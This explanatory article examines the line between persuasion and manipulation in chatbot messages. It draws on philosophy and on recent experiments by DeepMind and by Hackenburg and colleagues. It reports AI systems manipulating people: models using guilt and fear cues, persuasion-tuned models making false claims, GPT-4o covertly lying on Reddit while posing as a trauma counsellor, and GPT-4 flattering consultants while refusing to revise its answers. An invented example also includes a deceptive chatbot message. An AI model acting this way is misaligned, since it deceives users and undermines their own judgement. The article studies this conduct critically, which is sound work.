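# Benevolent persuasion and manipulation in AI-generated messages

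## Persuasion, manipulation and messages written by machines

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Advertisers, doctors, preachers and friends all practise it, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write persuasive messages too. A model can write a message that gets someone to drop a dangerous habit, or one that gets them to hand over their savings. Most people would call only the second message manipulation, but the distinction is hard to draw in general, because a message can give sound reasons while hiding who profits from it, or play on the recipient's feelings and still do them a great deal of good.

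### The basic terms

Authors disagree about what "persuasion" means. Some exclude manipulation from it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, writes that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation gets round that process by deceiving them. Others use "persuasion" for both, so a friend who gets you to see a film has persuaded you whether they described the plot or sulked. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) follows this wider use, partly because people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative means. The wider use suits AI-generated messages better for the same reason. Experimenters who measure how far a chatbot changed someone's opinion have usually not separated its fair arguments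 from its unfair ones.

Simon has in mind the narrower idea of rational persuasion, which is influence by relevant facts and sound reasons that the recipient can examine and reject. A doctor uses it when she explains what a drug does and what will happen without it, then leaves the patient to decide. Coercion uses force or threats strong enough that nobody could reasonably expect the victim to resist, as when a mugger threatens someone with a knife.

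Manipulation falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1980s work on informed consent in medicine. A doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are more familiar cases.

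These examples suggest a rough definition of manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people normally think is wrong. A man who puts on a suit for a job interview influences the panel without threatening anyone or giving much of a reason, yet few people would call him a manipulator. The definition does not identify what separates him from the sulking doctor, and philosophers disagree about what does.

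The encyclopedia entry also treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. An influence can be manipulative without being wrong. For example, an interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions until she reveals where a bomb is has manipulated her, but most people would still want him to do it.

In psychology, cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs, which people are motivated to reduce. A smoker who knows that smoking is harmful can reduce it by quitting or by deciding that the risk is exaggerated. Consonance is the fit between a message and what the recipient already believes, values or does.

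*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a paper in consumer research, uses the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Someone who knows that an influencer took money for a recommendation may start to question it, while a follower who doesn't know may go by the influencer's looks or popularity. Reactance is people's resistance when they feel a threat to their freedom to decide, as when a teenager wants to go to a party more because his parents said no.

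### Benevolence as a part of trust

Benevolence, the persuader's real concern for the recipient's good, resembles a concept in research on trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It traces trust to the truster's general readiness to trust and to three qualities of the other party. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive. The paper's example of benevolence is a mentor who wants to help a protégé although nobody requires it and the mentor gets no outside reward.

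Each of these can vary independently. A manager may be highly skilled and perfectly honest but feel no attachment to a particular employee, so the employee would be taking a risk by confessing mistakes to him. A well-meaning manager who lacks the necessary ability may damage the employee's career while trying to help.

Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain why people trust, so they defined benevolence as a belief the truster holds about the other party. That belief can be false, as it is when a confidence trickster convinces victims that he means well. Perceived benevolence therefore differs from actual benevolence, and a chatbot's message could have either without the other.

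Mayer and colleagues also proposed that perceived benevolence matters more as two parties continue to deal with each other, and that early on people rely more on what they can learn about the other's integrity. Someone reading a first message from an unfamiliar chatbot has no past dealings with it to judge by. The model may not apply to chatbots at all, since it covers trust in a party that the truster sees as acting by its own will.

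### What changes when a machine writes

When a friend urges you to stop smoking, the same person chooses the words and wants the result. With a chatbot, the model chooses the words, but the aims behind them can come from different parties. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, and a deployer, the company, campaign or person that puts the system to use, sets its instructions. The developer may want a truthful assistant while the deployer wants sales. Training may also have given the model tendencies that neither of them intended. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that persuasive AI could strengthen both the corporations, campaigns and states that use it and the firms that build it, because those firms can decide which positions their models will argue for.

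The recipient sees only text, with no face to read or shared history to judge by, and cannot tell from how well it is written whether somebody earns a commission on it. Text is also a poor guide to whether the writer is telling the truth. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with the audience's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

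People also seem to resist persuasion less when they think a machine is writing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting position, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved more towards the opposing view, probably because they saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought its position was fixed in advance.

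The example topic is mild, and participants who know that the writer is an AI still do not know what the AI is for. This may explain why knowing about the AI did not put them on their guard.

### How persuasive AI is now

Until recently, AI looked about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders, although results varied a lot between studies. The models, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and in four of the seven studies they wrote single messages instead of holding conversations.

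Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models against much stronger opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work, and an Oxford ethics committee approved it. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

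The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare and competed for cash bonuses.

AI was more persuasive than the humans in every comparison. In the first two experiments, it moved attitudes by about 14 points relative to the control group, and no individual human persuader did better. It beat the champion debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment and the canvassers by 5.9 points in the third.

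The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. Coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed.

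That restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, which makes it harder to argue that fact-heavy persuasion is rational persuasion, even though a message full of facts looks like an appeal to reason.

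The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of this effect had faded when the researchers went back to their participants in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When participants in the donation experiment had a new £1 to give away, neither kind of persuader still had a detectable effect.

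### The gap between laboratory and world

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has not had the effects outside the laboratory that one would expect if it persuades this well. A few campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which should be an ideal setting. One campaign reported that 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and that only 10 to 20% of those continued for an hour or more. The covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject did no better, with none of the five scoring above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

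Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, at least $187 million in all, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This argument is weak, and the reply rate is better evidence, because many things affect an election and an advertisement is not a conversation.

It also fits Simon's explanation that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Experimenters pay their participants to listen, as Hackenburg and colleagues concede. Their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few strangers would talk to a chatbot for that long unpaid. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) puts AI's overall persuasive ability, counting everything from sales talk to mass propaganda, somewhere between that of the median person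 and the median professional. Linch adds that a choice about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations.

But Linch also reports a contrary case. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o, an older model, post covertly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, where it changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of real users. It lied freely to do so, and in one instance posed as a trauma counsellor. People go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the posts already had their readers' attention.

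The gap is probably real, but it seems to be mainly a gap in reach, so it is less reassuring about people who started the conversation themselves.

### One smoker, four messages

Simon counts helping people quit smoking among the benign uses of persuasive AI. The following case, in which a smoker asks a chatbot about his habit, is invented.

Martin is 44, smokes a pack a day and has two children. He has asked a chatbot about a paid programme for people who want to quit. Smokers who join it are more likely to quit than those who try alone. The chatbot's reply comes in four versions, each from a different deployer.

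- Version A sets out the evidence for the programme fairly, including the price and the number of people who relapse. Its first sentence names the sponsor, the company that sells the programme.
- Version B contains the same evidence, word for word. The deployer earns a commission on every smoker who signs up, and the message does not mention it.
- Version C gives no evidence. "Your daughter lies awake listening to you cough," it reads. "How many more years of that does she get?" The deployer is a charity that takes no money from anyone and wants Martin to live. He joins, feeling wretched, and the programme helps him.
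- Version D is friendly. It agrees with Martin that he can stop whenever he likes, and adds that he will know when the time is right. The deployer sells cigarettes and wrote the chatbot's instructions so that he keeps buying them. He puts the phone down feeling better.

Martin receives only one of the four, and he knows nothing about the deployer beyond what the message tells him.

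## The view that manipulation lies in how a message works on reasoning

Martin knows almost nothing about who is behind his message, so we can start with how the message itself changes his mind. Many philosophers think this is what determines whether a message is manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people reasons to weigh without impairing their judgement, whereas manipulating someone, as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz put it, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

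The best reason to judge the means of persuasion is that persuasion can seem manipulative even when its results are good. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and feels drawn to go back, and a friend plays on her emotions to stop her. The friend probably did right, but it would have been better to stop her without manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how a choice appears that steer people towards a better option. Patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate. People who find it manipulative for a surgeon to choose the first wording for that reason already know that it may benefit the patients.

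### Bypassing reason and damaging it

On the simplest account, manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Hardly anything would then count as manipulation. Even a guilt trip would not, because the victim deliberates, thinking about the aggrieved relative and deciding to give in.

Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation, on the other hand, is too broad, because some of these influences aren't obviously manipulative. For example, a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, and an appeal to the Golden Rule works by getting people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end.

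Several philosophers hold that manipulation impairs reasoning without bypassing it. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, so a manipulator may push just as hard when the reasons are bad. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators need their victims to reason, because their plans work through that reasoning. Iago, for example, relies on Othello's reasoning when he leaves a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

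In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Philosophers call the result a faulty mental state. On this view, lying is one kind of manipulation and a guilt trip is another, because it makes the victim feel more guilt than they deserve to.

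This account doesn't easily explain pressure, because the patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor may believe nothing false. In a 2025 book, Noggle added a second kind of mistake, akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. On this "Mistake Account", nagging works when the target gives in to something they still think they should refuse. That fits a lot of nagging but probably not all pressure, since the patient may reasonably judge that keeping the doctor's goodwill is worth taking the drug.

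Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines whether a belief or reason is faulty, and this matters more for chatbots. In his 1996 paper, Noggle used the manipulator's own standards, as did Claudia Mills, who described a manipulator as offering reasons he knows to be bad. Others, including Jason Hanna, consider whether the belief or reason really is faulty. A language model may have no view about which reasons are bad, in which case it could never count as manipulative under the first standard. It could under the second, since one can check whether a claim is false or a danger exaggerated without settling what the model intends, if it intends anything.

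### A definition for AI output

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote a definition along these lines. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. The system produces and communicates it in a manner likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
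2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output meets only the first condition.

The third condition is needed because people often rely on mental shortcuts, and a writer can use one to help them. For instance, a writer might put the most serious side effect first because readers remember what comes first. The definition does not require intention. El-Sayed and colleagues quote an older account in which manipulation is intentional and covert, but their own wording requires only that the output be "likely" to have these effects.

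This view distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in how a message influences someone, and outcome harm lies in what the person then believes or does. A chatbot does both if it convinces a lonely user that he has no friends and he hurts himself as a result. Perfectly rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows about the child's allergy. On this view, manipulation always does some process harm, though other considerations may outweigh it.

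The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes that last claim. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Defenders can answer that a person who acts on false information is less able to get what they want, even if nobody took the choice away. That seems right about deception and exaggerated fears, but it is less convincing about flattery between lovers, where it is hard to say what either has lost.

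El-Sayed and colleagues examine the process of persuasion for reasons specific to AI. A chatbot can adjust its tactics as the user replies, and it can shift someone's views over a long period in steps too small to notice. People review very few of these conversations, so a tactic may reach many other users before anyone sees a bad outcome.

Proponents of this view concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame a client about her body in the same conversation.

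### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind based experiments on the distinction between process and outcome. They ran nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: Britain (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762).

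Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. About a third learned from information cards. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had instructions to push them towards one side. For half of the chat group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, which they call explicit steering. For the other half, the model had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiment compares a chatbot with one-sided written information.

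In the policy studies, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give away part of a bonus (£3 in Britain). In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000 or its equivalent between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake an extra £1 on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves people groggy and a slower one that does not. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a trial. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and organisations, and told participants so at the end.

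The table shows how much the chatbot changed the odds of each outcome compared with the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. The first number in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only the goal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew much stronger | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
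| Belief switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Odds ratios can make effects look larger than they are, so it helps to see the percentages too. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the advice, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 65% with the manipulative model and 62% with the goal-only model.

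The effects were largest in finance, but some of them may not be manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details than cards did. If so, some participants changed their minds because they understood the funds better, or thought they did. The outcome measure counts any change in the direction the model promoted, and someone who moves money into a steadier fund is not obviously harmed.

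In health, the model was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief when it was given only the goal. Participants there found it repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to its information sheet. The health cards were also more persuasive than the cards on other topics, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

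Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, although their beliefs grew stronger less often. But these comparisons pool the chatbot and card groups, so the differences may partly reflect how people in each country respond to such tasks in general.

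### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

To measure process harm, the team counted eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of outsiders
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the participant
- raising doubts about the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

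Another language model counted the cues, and only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the goal. So the model sometimes used these tactics without being told to.

In public policy, the first model did not do significantly better than the second on any of the four outcomes, though it should have done much better if cues were what changed people's minds. Across all three domains, it did significantly better on three of the twelve outcomes, all of them changes of belief in finance or health, where nobody had counted the cues. Its odds ratios were slightly higher nearly everywhere, so the instruction to manipulate may have had a small effect that the studies could not reliably detect.

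Part of the explanation is that different cues were associated with different outcomes. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs were more likely to move toward its position where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the three most common cues, so a model that manipulated more also used more of the tactics associated with failing to persuade.

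These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. Causation may also run the other way, if the model appealed to guilt when it was already losing the argument. What the other party says does seem to affect how often the cues appear. When language models played the participants, cue rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to differences in how real and simulated people behave in conversation.

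Both versions of the model also argued for their side throughout the conversation. If most of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments, a few extra appeals to fear would not have changed the result much.

Errors in the counting are another possible reason. The language model that counted the cues matched experts' labels on 94.8% of clear examples, but it matched laypeople's labels on only 57.3% of borderline ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement on the borderline examples was 0.15 with the model and slightly below zero with laypeople. Counts this noisy would hide part of any link between cues and outcomes.

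Someone who judges manipulation by its means can accept all this, since a guilt trip that fails is still an attempt to manipulate. But Akbulut and colleagues had also hoped that if cues predicted outcomes, developers could estimate a model's manipulative effect from its replies alone before releasing it. For now that would not work, and the two harms need separate tests.

### An AI that defended its answers

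In DeepMind's experiments the model had a side to argue for, but Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which the users only wanted help with their work. Management consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study involved 244 consultants. Walsh follows the 72 who tried to check the model's answers. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

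When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it. It first gave more statistics to support its original conclusion. If they kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but did not change its answer. It then used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. It might tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that the model supplied large amounts of unrequested data, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

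This resembles Gorin's idea of influence that fails to track reasons. A good analyst also produces more figures when a client has doubts, but changes the recommendation if the client turns out to be right. The charge against GPT-4 therefore depends on whether its answers were wrong. Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and says that as a business student he might have defended his approach against a professor too. He also notes that the model dates from 2023. Both objections are fair. The study is decent evidence that a model can resort to salesmanship without being told to persuade, but newer models may do it more or less often.

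### Apt emotions

The objection from the smoking pictures still needs an answer, because a smoker has good reason to be afraid. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound thinking takes in relevant emotional information. Noggle's standard also allows for this, since it counts fear as a fault only when the fear does not fit the danger. A message that frightens a smoker in proportion to the real risk would improve his reasoning.

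Applying this view requires someone to decide how much fear or guilt is suitable, and for guilt that is a moral judgement. In DeepMind's evaluation, an appeal to fear counts as manipulative only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one, but an appeal to guilt counts whenever it makes someone feel that they have acted badly or caused harm, whether or not they have. A message telling a drunk driver that he could have killed someone would therefore count as manipulative, although the guilt is deserved. Requiring the guilt to be exaggerated or undeserved would fix this, but it would also give the judges more borderline cases to disagree about.

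### Facts that nobody has time to check

Facts cause the opposite problem, because a message full of them looks like rational persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training for persuasiveness increased the models' persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models had smaller effects.

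These methods worked because the models could find and use information quickly. Wherever the methods made a model more persuasive, they also systematically made it less accurate. This may be because a model pushed to make more claims runs out of well-supported ones. The false claims misrepresent information, so they meet the second condition in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition even if the model was not trying to deceive anyone.

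True claims can also be a problem. According to The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), an opinion column, models such as GPT-4o made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation when researchers told them to concentrate on facts and information. The column likens this to bombarding the other side with so many facts and figures that they become hard to pick apart. At about one claim every 24 seconds, hardly anyone can check a statistic on healthcare funding before the next claim arrives.

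Defenders can reply that such a flood of claims was never rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues say that in rational persuasion the evidence has to withstand the recipient's scrutiny, which it cannot do if the recipient has no chance to scrutinise it. This is a good reply, but it makes the verdict depend on the reader. A health economist might easily assess 25 claims that would overwhelm someone else, so the same text would be informative for one and manipulative for the other. Nobody could then tell whether a message was manipulative from its text alone, although being able to do so was supposed to be an advantage of judging the means.

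### Does persuasive AI make people less rational?

In *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna doubts that AI poses a special threat to rationality. McKenna assumes something close to the best case, in which a chatbot offers real arguments for a conclusion its owner endorses. Someone might hear good arguments for lower taxes from such a chatbot, think them over and become less sure that the rich should pay more. That person has responded to evidence, whoever is right about tax, and it is hard to see what would be irrational about doing so.

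Trust is the obvious difficulty. Few people can evaluate economic data, so they judge an argument about growth partly by who is making it. McKenna answers that chatbots make mistakes, but people do too, and people also lie. Unless AI is far less reliable than people, its mistakes are no reason to single it out. People also often have no better alternative, since hardly anyone can work out tax policy alone and few have friends who are well informed and trustworthy on every subject.

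The accuracy results weaken McKenna's answer about reliability, at least for models tuned to persuade. They do not refute it, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared models under different training and instructions, and that comparison cannot show that a human campaigner would have been more accurate.

Another worry applies even if the chatbot's arguments are good. People often take their failure to answer an argument as a sign that it is sound. McKenna notes that a language model will argue that eating meat is wrong and, if asked, that it is perfectly all right. If a model can make either case hard to answer, a reader's failure to answer it is weaker evidence of soundness than it used to be. The reader who changed his mind about tax may still be rational, but he has less reason to be confident.

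McKenna's own concern is political. People depend on each other for arguments, and a public debate goes well when it contains a fair sample of the arguments on each side. AI can produce arguments in enormous numbers, but only a few companies can afford to build the models, and they could skew the supply of arguments even with good intentions. McKenna wrote when AI seemed roughly as persuasive as people. AI has since outperformed debaters and canvassers, which strengthens the concern. Every reader might reason well about the arguments they see and still get a lopsided set, and someone who examines one message at a time would not notice.

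### The verdict on Martin's messages

Version A is rational persuasion. It gives Martin relevant facts, including the relapses and the price, and he can weigh them and say no.

Version D is manipulation because it strengthens Martin's belief that he can stop whenever he likes, which is probably false, and tells him to wait for a right moment that may never come. He keeps smoking, so there is also outcome harm. Yet the message is calm and friendly, with no fear, guilt, urgency or pressure. Someone checking it against DeepMind's list of eight cues might well find none.

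Version C would fail that check because it appeals to guilt. It is harder to judge by Noggle's standard. Martin's smoking may be hurting his daughter, in which case some guilt would be fitting. But unless Martin mentioned it, the chatbot has no basis for saying that she lies awake at night, and may have made that up. The message also focuses his attention on her and leaves out whether the programme works, which is what he asked. Version C is therefore probably manipulation, and it does process harm even though the outcome is good. The charge would be much weaker if the detail about his daughter were true and the message also described the programme.

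If only a message's effect on reasoning matters, it is hard to call version B manipulative and not version A, because both give Martin the same evidence, word for word. A defender could say that leaving out the commission misrepresents version B as disinterested advice, so Martin trusts it more than he should. Akbulut and colleagues can object to the omission more directly, since they include transparent goals in their description of rational persuasion. In both cases, the problem with version B is that the deployer withheld something from Martin, not that the evidence or argument is flawed.

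## The view that manipulation lies in a concealed purpose

If the problem with version B is what the deployer withheld, concealment may be what makes influence manipulative in general. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend an influential version of this idea in *Online Manipulation*, where they define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. On this definition, a manipulator changes someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without the person noticing, or in a way that prevents them from noticing.

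Susser and colleagues give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers come later in summer, so the staff would earn more commission. She can also offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who goes home. The threat leaves the staff little choice, but in every case they know what she wants and how she is trying to get it. A manipulator hides this from people. Susser and colleagues say that people feel used when they are coerced and played when they are manipulated.

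On this view, awareness matters more than rationality. Suppose a woman loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one case, her friends parade the finest martinis in front of her, and she gives in. In another, her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol in places where she will probably see them. She stays sober, which she agrees is the better choice.

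Susser and colleagues call only the second case manipulation. In the first, the woman knew what her friends were doing and could take it into account. In the second, she thought she was making up her own mind, and would later discover that she had been following somebody else's plan. Many people would still think worse of the friends with the martinis, which is compatible with the account because people can treat each other badly without manipulating each other.

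### Weak points

Hidden influence usually works through some weakness in how people decide, such as a mental shortcut, a feeling like guilt, or a lack of information. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three scholars, describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits such weaknesses.

Susser and colleagues apply this to Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber showed drivers maps that mixed current and predicted demand, which misled them about where they would earn more. This seems clearly manipulative to Susser and colleagues. The app also lined up a driver's next ride before the current one ended, leaving less time to decide whether to stop work. Susser and colleagues do not think this was obviously manipulative, because drivers could see what was happening. They also do not consider the messages telling drivers that they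 were $10 short of some arbitrary total manipulative, but they would worry if the app secretly timed such messages to when a driver's bills were due.

Such targeting makes manipulation more effective, but Susser and colleagues treat only hiddenness as strictly necessary. A chatbot may need less surveillance than Uber would to find a person's weak point, since people often tell it about their debts and worries.

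### Three things a message can hide

Someone who uses AI to write a message can hide that a machine wrote it, that it is meant to persuade, or who gains if it succeeds. They can reveal any one of these and hide the others. For example, a shop may disclose that its chatbot is an AI but not which brands pay the shop. A campaign volunteer may openly ask for votes but post AI-written text under her own name.

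A law that only required chatbots to identify themselves as machines would leave the aim and the beneficiary hidden. Intent disclosure goes further. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants were told a chatbot's specific motives.

No message can reveal everything about itself, so the view needs a criterion for which omissions matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this criterion is too hard to spell out. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work.

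Susser and colleagues answer that cigarette warnings don't have to state their purpose to avoid being manipulative, because people can already guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the public would have good reason to feel manipulated, even though the packets would look exactly the same. Whether concealment is manipulative depends on whether it violates an assumption that people can usually rely on.

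This is a useful test, and it explains why the same omission can matter in one place and not in another. People expect a machine to answer when they open a chatbot, but may expect other people when they join a discussion forum. But the test depends on how trusting people are. If everyone came to assume that chatbots earn secret commissions, hiding a commission would no longer defeat anyone's assumptions and might no longer count as manipulation. It would be odd if companies could make a practice acceptable just by doing it until people expected it.

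### Open pressure

The most familiar objection is that some manipulation is open. The philosopher Anne Barnhill gives the example of a blatant guilt trip, and Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that he can beat her to a promotion. Both victims know what is going on.

Susser and colleagues deny that these are cases of manipulation. They say that if the colleague cannot resist the drink, the employee has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has simply acted on a bad reason.

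This reply is not very convincing. The employee hasn't threatened anyone, so calling his conduct coercion stretches the word too far. The colleague did act on a bad reason, but that description leaves out that the employee deliberately exploited her addiction. Susser and colleagues could still condemn him under another name, and the dispute would then be partly about words. It would still have practical effects, because a check that looked only for concealment would pass a companion chatbot that openly sulked whenever its user tried to log off.

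Other philosophers have tried to defend the view by saying that manipulators hide their intentions, not the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, better than it fits a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know exactly what the teenager wants. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators use methods that let them plausibly deny their intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even this requirement may be too strong, because nagging and peer pressure seem to work, and to be manipulative, without such deniability.

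Concealing a purpose may be just one of several ways to manipulate. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. That definition covers both Iago and the employee with the drink, but it no longer explains what the two have in common. At least one later philosopher drops concealment from the definition and calls manipulation careless influence.

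### Influence that nobody notices

The opposite objection is that much honest influence goes unnoticed. A doctor may slow her voice to calm a frightened patient, who feels calmer without knowing why. A cafeteria may put fruit within easy reach, and customers take more of it.

Susser and colleagues agree that people never see everything that influences them, but reply that an influence counts as manipulation only if somebody means it to be hidden, so accidental effects do not count. They also say that nudges are manipulative if they are hidden and exploit a weakness, whereas most of the nudges that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommend are transparent and help to correct such weaknesses. They are less sure about a campaign in Minnesota that encouraged people to pay tax by telling them that 90% of residents already did. The figure was true, but the purpose of citing it may have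 been hidden.

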